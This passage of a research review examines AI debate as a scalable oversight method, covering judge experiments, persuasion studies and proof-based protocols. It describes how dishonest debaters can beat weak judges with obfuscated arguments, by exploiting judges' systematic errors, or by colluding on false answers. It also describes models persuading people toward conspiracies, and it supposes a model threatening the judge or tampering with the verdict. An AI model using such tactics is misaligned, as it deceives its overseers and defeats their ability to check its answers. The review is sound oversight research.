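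The study included 507 people in five conditions, but its main result comes from 92 of them. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 (p = 0.028). Nineteen people moved from the wrong answer to the right one and four moved the other way. In consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57% to 73%.

The 16-point gain probably overstates the benefit, because this group happened to start unusually low. In two other conditions, people also judged the same kind of debate alone before discussing it. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% among 127 people in one, and from 50.5% to 54.3% among 105 in the other. Neither rise was statistically significant by itself. Across all three groups, 324 people in total, accuracy rose by about ten points, as 58 people switched to the right answer and 25 to the wrong one. Chance would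 rarely produce a difference that large, so the benefit still looks real.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People (three conditions pooled) | 48% | 59% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72% | 48% |

Among the models in the table, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma 3 4B's loss were statistically significant. The paper's title contrasts people, who correct themselves, with weaker models, which don't. That describes the changes fairly, but every proprietary model was far more accurate than people both before and after the debate. These models' training data probably included the facts, so the debate could add little to their accuracy and could still mislead them, while a person who starts at chance has much more room to improve.

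Carro and colleagues suggest another explanation, that debate works best when the judge is somewhat weaker than the debaters, but not far weaker. Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close in ability to Claude Opus 4.5 to benefit, and Gemma 3 4B may be too weak to follow the debate. Kenton and colleagues' results for their four judges fit this explanation. GPT-5.2 fits less well, because it benefited from debate even though it is probably closer to the debater in ability than Claude Sonnet 4 is. Carro and colleagues call the explanation tentative because people and models differ in more than ability.

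The team also tried to give the models wrong beliefs through instructions. When told to hold the false general belief, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13% of the time before debates and 8% after. With the true belief, it went from 91% to 93%, so the debates mostly reinforced whichever view it was given. Gemini 2.5 Pro was easier to correct, and its accuracy with the false belief rose from 4% to 20%. But the instructions told each judge both to stay faithful to its assigned view and to give it up for a good enough reason, so the results may reflect how a model handles conflicting instructions more than how it changes its mind.

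Like the COVID-19 study, this one didn't vary the debaters' skill. The team also wrote the statements themselves, and no specialists checked them.

### Would several judges do better?

Human judges did better when their verdicts were combined. Carro and colleagues grouped the judges into threes after the fact and took each group's majority verdict. The accuracy of these majority verdicts rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, or from 45.8% to 65.3% when more confident judges were given more weight. Discussion after the debate produced no measurable improvement for the people who took part in it.

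Panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies did not benefit from discussion. When three copies discussed a debate without having to agree, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, lone judges were more likely to switch when they were wrong than when they were right, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. The mixed panels also gave each judge a different personal background, which might explain the benefit instead. Either way, adding judges with the same weaknesses is unlikely to help, because the same debater can fool all of them.

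### Does the truth need an opponent to win people over?

The before-and-after verdicts let us compare how easily truth and falsehood change people's minds. The table gives the share of judges who switched, calculated from the published results. Its first two rows cover only judges with mainstream views about COVID-19.

| What the judges heard | Wrong judges who switched to the truth | Right judges who switched to the falsehood |
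|---|---|---|
| Debate about COVID-19 | 43% | 13% |
| Consultant contradicting them about COVID-19 | 78% | 61% |
| Debate about science and technology | 35% | 16% |

A consultant who disagreed with human judges changed their minds more often than a debate did, but moved them toward the truth only slightly more often than away from it. In debates, the debater arguing for the truth was two to three times as likely to change a judge's mind as the debater arguing for the falsehood. Having an opponent made judges harder to persuade, especially those who were already right.

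*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), a much larger study of one-sided persuasion, found even less advantage for the truth. In it, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. Across four experiments and several leading models, the truth had no consistent advantage, and the models could raise belief in a conspiracy substantially as well as lower it. Participants rated the model as more informative and collaborative when it promoted the conspiracy, and came away trusting AI more.

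The truth did have an advantage in what people were willing to share. When participants wrote mock social media posts, debunking the conspiracy improved the posts a good deal, while promoting it had little effect.

The experiment shows that people can't be relied on to notice when a single persuasive model is misleading them. It had no condition with an opponent, so it doesn't show whether debate would have protected these participants. Constraining a model to tell the truth, the exception in the title, offers little help in a debate with assigned sides, because one debater has to defend a false answer. Verified quotes are a partial substitute for that constraint.

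### What if the models settle the disagreement themselves?

If the judge is the weak point, one remedy is to give it less to decide. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) start with two strong models that have given different answers to a question, one of them correct. In each turn, both models read the other's argument, look for the crux (the premise or step on which the disagreement depends), and either keep their own answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or run out of turns, and a weaker judge then reads the exchange and gives the final answer. For comparison, the team ran debates in which each model had to keep defending its original answer.

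On expert-level exam questions from three benchmarks, judges were right 62.1% of the time with disagreement resolution and 49.2% with debate. The benefit of disagreement resolution was greatest when the judge was much weaker than the two models, and reached 27.5 points in one condition.

The 49.2% result counts against debate, because a judge that picked one of the two answers at random would score 50%. The truthful side won only about half the time even though no debater had to lie, since each defended the answer it had reached itself. The questions were hard enough that two strong models disagreed on them, so the figure doesn't carry over to easier questions, but a weak judge would need the most help on hard questions like these.

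The team's analysis shows where the improvement comes from. Let q be the judge's chance of choosing correctly between two competing answers. Ignoring rare cases where the judge picks something else,

accuracy with debate = q

accuracy with disagreement resolution = chance that both models settle on the truth + chance that they still disagree × q

Suppose the two models agree on the correct answer in 55% of debates and on the wrong one in 25%, and still disagree in the other 20% (invented figures).

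| Judge's chance of choosing correctly (q) | Debate | Disagreement resolution |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 65% |
| 70% | 70% | 69% |
| 90% | 90% | 73% |

Disagreement resolution helps the weak judge because the models do most of the judging, but it hurts the strong judge, which accepts agreed answers that it could have corrected after a debate. With these figures, debate becomes the better method once q passes about 69%. Jiang and colleagues prove more generally that disagreement resolution is at least as accurate as debate when the judge is weak enough and the models' confidence is reasonably reliable.

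Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are truth-seeking, and their method depends on this. They say that debate and disagreement resolution are similarly vulnerable to dishonest models, which seems too generous to their own method. Two dishonest models could agree on a false answer, and the analysis assumes that the judge accepts an agreed answer almost every time. In a debate with assigned sides, one debater always has a reason to object.

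## What does theory predict for debaters far stronger than the judge?

With perfect debaters and a judge who never errs on a small question, the truthful side wins every time. Real debaters aren't perfect, and a strong one may be able to build an argument whose flaw an equally strong opponent can't find. Newer rules for debate avoid this problem for some questions, but not when the answer depends on every step of a long argument. All these guarantees weaken if the judge makes predictable mistakes.

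### Narrowing the dispute

Suppose two debaters disagree about the sum of 1,024 numbers. The truthful debater says 500,000 and the liar says 500,100. The judge can do simple addition but has time to look up only one number in the list. The rules require the liar to give a subtotal for each half of the list. The true subtotals are 260,000 and 240,000. The liar's subtotals must add up to 500,100, so at least one must be wrong. The liar gives 260,000 and 240,100, and the truthful debater disputes the second.

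The liar then has to split 240,100 the same way, and the debaters keep halving the disputed part of the list. After ten splits only one number is left. The liar has to claim it is 537, the judge looks it up and finds 437, and the truthful debater wins. Spreading the error over both halves wouldn't have helped the liar, because the truthful debater could then have pursued either half.

Doubling the length of the list adds only one more split, and the judge still looks up a single number. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) studies this more generally by counting the bits of a debate's transcript that a judge must inspect to decide correctly. It finds that very few are enough, even for complex problems.

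The general proof treats debate as a game like chess. A claim is true exactly when its defender can answer every objection, then every objection to that answer, and so on. Irving, Christiano and Amodei showed that a judge limited to quick calculations could use such debates to settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, however long it takes. Without an opponent, the judge could only confirm answers that have short proofs.

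According to the proof, the truthful side's win rate must approach 100% as debaters approach perfect play, but it could still fall at some stages as they improve.

### What the proof assumes

The proof needs several things to be true:

- The truthful debater can work out the right answer to every smaller question, however much computation that takes.
- The question breaks down into steps that a person can check.
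- The judge is never wrong about the final step.
- Both debaters know what the judge will accept.

The first assumption is easy to meet for sums, because anyone who can add can find the wrong subtotal. In other subjects, there may be a winning reply that no debater can find. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* about the earlier theory, which mostly assumes the debaters already know how to win.

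The second assumption excludes much of what experts know. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, distinguish between knowledge gained by step-by-step reasoning and knowledge gained by seeing many examples. An experienced physicist may be 90% sure of an answer but unable to write an argument that would make a layperson equally sure. Debate is much better suited to the first kind. Lechner and colleagues suspect that AI's advantage over people will lie mostly in the second. Their example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It seems to solve a very hard computational problem, but probably succeeds because it has learned which kinds of proteins nature produces.

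### A flaw that neither debater can find

Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges on physics questions. Dishonest debaters found ways to win, and the team changed the rules to stop them.

| Dishonest tactic | New rule |
|---|---|
| Steering away from weak points | Debaters state separate claims, and the debate continues on one disputed claim |
| Making true claims that mislead when taken together | The opponent can dispute whether the claims support the answer |
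| Using a vague term and defining it later | The opponent can question a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement |
| Going round in circles | A debater must give up part of its score to choose the next claim |

(Nobody can save a copy of a human debater, so a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered the questions instead.)

One tactic still worked after all of these changes. A dishonest debater could build a long argument in which nearly every step was true. The opponent knew the conclusion was false, and therefore that the argument contained a mistake, but couldn't find it. The team called this an obfuscated argument.

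They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes that nobody had found when they wrote. The truthful debater says the number has smaller factors, citing a test that detects such numbers without finding the factors and a proof that the test works. The liar picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. Both debaters know at least one of these claims is false, but a debater who could always tell which one to dispute could use that ability to find the factors. The truthful debater can only say there must be a mistake, and the liar can say the same about the proof of the test.

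Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge for long, because checking the proof of the test is visibly easier than finding the factors. The physics debates worried them more. They built obfuscated arguments for questions about an iceberg, a train on a circular track, and a ball on a string. In one argument, the false answer "It speeds up" depended on answering yes to two smaller questions, each of which depended on others. At the early branches, the truthful debater couldn't tell which half contained the mistake, and could find it reliably only by checking every step.

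The judge couldn't identify these arguments by their length, because the true answers also needed long arguments. The team partly wrote out two arguments for true answers, and each already had around 30 steps with less than half of it expanded. When the debaters reached steps small enough to judge, their probabilities were at most about as far apart as 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the truth, which is hard for someone who isn't a physicist.

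### How to build one

The method works even in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, the liar picks a statement A that neither debater can settle. It then claims that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is true, the second is false, because a true statement can't imply a false one, and if A is false, the first is false. Since the opponent can't settle A, it doesn't know which claim to dispute.

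The liar can defend each of the two claims in the same way, using another unsettled statement. Each round doubles the number of steps, and exactly one is still false. After 20 rounds there are about a million steps, and someone who checked 1,000 at random would have about a 0.1% chance of finding the false one.

Greater skill doesn't necessarily help the truthful side. Stronger debaters can work out whether harder statements are true, but a stronger liar can also build an argument from harder statements. The truthful side gains only if debaters' ability to find flaws grows faster than their ability to hide them. Its advantage could therefore grow in short disputes, where a good debater can find any flaw, and disappear in long ones.

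The judge can't solve the problem by distrusting long arguments, since it would also reject true conclusions that need them. Any single step the judge checks will be correct if the argument is honest, and almost always correct even if the argument is obfuscated.

One solution readers suggested was for both sides to write out their whole argument first, so that each could quote the other's unsupported statements. The team agreed that this would work, but only for arguments short enough to write out. Another was for the truthful debater to argue that its opponent's whole argument looked suspicious. But the debater's reasons may come from experience, such as a feeling that a certain approach to a physics problem gets messy, and a judge can't check that.

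### Limiting the truthful side's work

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) weakened the first assumption of the 2018 proof with a method called doubly-efficient debate. As Elasky and colleagues summarise it, the honest debater needs only a practical amount of computation, and the dishonest one gains nothing from having exponentially more.

In the simplest version, one debater writes out its reasoning in steps that a person could judge. The other names a step it disputes, and the judge rules on that step alone. A truthful debater has to work through the reasoning once and compare its steps with its opponent's. It never has to solve a problem chosen by the liar, because all the steps are written out for it to check.

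This only works if the debater can write the steps down. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an overview by the method's inventors, points out that a model may reach an answer quickly in its own terms even when an argument that people could judge would be far too long to produce. For example, a strong chess program might evaluate a position almost at once, but showing every line of play behind that evaluation would take billions of moves. The debaters then have to break the problem into parts and explore only some of them, as in the sum, and the liar can again hide a flaw in the unexplored parts.

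### Putting a probability on every step

In 2025 the same three researchers proposed prover-estimator debate, which lets the truthful side win without finding the flaw. (Guan and Hou trained small models on this format.) It works as follows:

1. The prover states an answer and breaks it into smaller claims that would together support it.
2. The estimator gives a probability that each claim is true.
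3. The prover picks one claim and says that its probability is too high or too low.
4. The debate continues on that claim in the same way until the question is small enough for the judge.

For example, suppose a liar presents an argument with 1,000 steps, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. The estimator gives every step a probability of 99.9%. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are true is only 37%, so the estimator can reject the conclusion without naming the mistake.

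The prover now has to show that one of these probabilities is wrong. This is like betting that a particular step is true, at a price of 0.999. The prover gains 0.001 if the step is true and loses 0.999 if it is false. If it picks a step at random, it wins 999 times in 1,000 and loses once, so on average it gains nothing. To do better, it must know something about where the flaw is. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), the guarantee is that, under certain stability assumptions, an honest debater can win with computing resources comparable to its opponent's.

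Stability matters because a dishonest estimator can use the same tactic against a true argument. Suppose all 1,000 steps are correct and the conclusion depends on every one. The estimator again gives 99.9% for each step and 37% overall. Even a prover that can detect the error can't show it to the judge, because each step's estimate is too low by only a thousandth and no judge can tell 99.9% from 100%.

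A truthful prover therefore needs a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion barely changes when the probabilities are slightly off. For example, if 700 of 1,000 water samples exceed a pollution limit, the claim that most of them do is still true even if quite a few measurements are wrong. A proof that needs all of its 1,000 steps fails if any step is wrong. Prover-estimator debate protects the judge from obfuscated arguments, but it also loses some true answers that have no stable argument.

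Irving said in an online comment that, in addition to stability, the prover must know how to answer the smaller claims correctly. Without this condition, a mathematician could make any problem count as stable by rewriting it so that plenty of independent evidence supported the answer, but the prover might be unable to answer the claims in the rewritten problem.

There is a limit to how far better rules can extend the guarantee. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) designed a new protocol and proved that no other protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can outperform it on the class of problems they study. Such a protocol can ask people for verdicts but can't use any knowledge of how they reach them. The proof connects stability to a measure of how easily changes to separate parts of a problem's input can alter its answer. To do better, researchers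 would have to learn something about how people judge, or narrow the class of problems.

### What if the judge makes mistakes?

So far the judge has always been right about the final step. Suppose instead that the judge misreads one number in every hundred. If the mistakes are random, the liar in the sum wins about 1% of the time. If the judge always misreads the same numbers, about ten in the list, a liar who knows which they are can put its false amount there and win every time. This is possible because narrowing the debate to one step, which saves the judge work, also lets the liar choose the step that decides the outcome.

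According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) showed that such systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win in recursive debates, which split a question into smaller ones. They argued that diverse juries might reduce the risk. If three judges each err 10% of the time, independently, their majority verdict is wrong 2.8% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, as often as a single judge.

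It may be hard to find language models that make independent mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) tested how well small models judge whether answers are correct. The best of ten juries, each with three judges, got 89.61% right, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes.

If a dishonest debater can choose the final step, it needs only one claim that fools the majority of the jury, so average accuracy is also the wrong target. Voudouris and colleagues argue that a jury has to judge correctly even the most misleading claim a dishonest debater could steer it to. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their jury experiments don't test this, because their debaters argued for statements fixed in advance.

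### Can debaters learn to find the truth this way?

Even with the right rules, training has to produce debaters that follow the winning strategy. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* calls this an "exploration guarantee" and lists it as a separate requirement, along with a solution to obfuscated arguments and good human input.

Lechner and colleagues study the problem as a series of rounds. In each round the debaters get a new question, one proposes an answer, both argue, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters never see the true answer, and at the start they know only a range of standards the judge might apply. Lechner and colleagues measure success by how many wrong answers the debaters propose before they learn.

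In some cases, debaters trying to beat each other never learn the judge's standard, while debaters working together learn it after a limited number of mistakes. One plausible reason is that a debater trying to win has no motive to make the arguments that would reveal most about that standard. But cooperation requires both debaters to argue in good faith, and developers can't assume good faith from the models that debate is meant to supervise.

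In debate, a judge with a low error rate can produce a model with a much higher one, because the judge's errors can do much more damage than in ordinary learning. Suppose debaters could master a task with at most ten mistakes if the judge were always right, but the judge gives a wrong verdict in 20 rounds. In the worst cases, the number of mistakes is then proportional to 10 × 20, or 200. In ordinary learning, where the learner sees an answer after every round and 20 of those answers are wrong, some methods keep the number of mistakes near 20, plus a term that grows more slowly.

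The team constructed these as worst cases, so they don't show how often training would go this badly. But they do show that a debater trained by a judge who is right 99% of the time won't necessarily be right 99% of the time.

### Two expectations

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Geoffrey Irving, first author of the 2018 proposal, expect very different things from this kind of work. They debated it for 90 minutes at a conference in August 2026, and gustaf (2026) published the exchange in *Transcript*. Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for more than two decades, opened by saying that he expects aligning superhuman AI to be "beyond the reach of current human institutions" or anything close to them. Irving, now chief scientist of Resolution, signalled strong disagreement.

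The theory partly supports Yudkowsky's pessimism. Every guarantee depends on conditions that a real system might not meet, and a capable liar could win if any one of them failed. The proofs also assume that debaters only argue. A model optimizing hard to win might instead try to threaten the judge or tamper with the computer that records the verdict, and rules for splitting up claims would not prevent that.

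The theory has also progressed in the way Irving's side would hope. In 2020, obfuscated arguments looked like a general objection to debate. By 2025, researchers could say which property of a question makes it safe from them, and look for that property in real questions. Despite his disagreement, Irving seems to think supervision is hard. He co-wrote *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026) with Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, which calls supervising modern AI a formidable challenge because it can solve expert-level problems and still fail in unintuitive ways.

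The proofs support Irving's view that a weak judge could supervise strong debaters under the right conditions. Yudkowsky's opening claim is about whether existing institutions would manage to create those conditions, which no theorem settles, so the two positions aren't exact opposites.

### What can the existing experiments test?

In the theory, the judge rules on one small step at the end of a long chain of objections, but in nearly all the experiments with language models, the judge reads a few short speeches and rules on the whole question. Kenton and colleagues found that extra rounds made no difference, but their rules didn't force the debaters to narrow the dispute, so they didn't test whether narrowing works.

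We can't learn much about obfuscated arguments from debates about stories hidden from the judge either. Both debaters can read the whole story, and speeches of 150 words leave little room to hide a flaw. Irving wrote that experiments since the original paper had been too underpowered to detect the problem, and that he hoped for datasets designed to probe it. The truthful side could therefore still lose long arguments, despite the widening advantage that Khan and colleagues found.

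Experiments on mathematics and code come closer to testing for obfuscated arguments, because a long solution can contain a mistake that a critic misses. A critic that misses the mistake may have judged the solution correct, or it may have judged the answer wrong but failed to find the error. Only the second case is an obfuscated argument. To separate the two, researchers would have to record the critic's judgment before the debate and compare it with what the critic shows the judge.

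The prediction about systematic errors has the most evidence, since training has already led debaters to exploit their judges' weaknesses. But *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* warns of "important disanalogies" between a weaker model judging a stronger one and people overseeing superhuman AI.

A direct test of obfuscation would start with long, correct proofs and insert one false step into each. The experimenters would tell both debaters that the conclusion no longer follows, but not where the mistake is. They could vary the length of the proof and the skill of the debaters. If stronger debaters found the mistake in longer proofs, skill would be helping the truthful side. A harder version would let the untruthful debater choose where to put the mistake, so that stronger debaters would be better at hiding mistakes as well as finding them.
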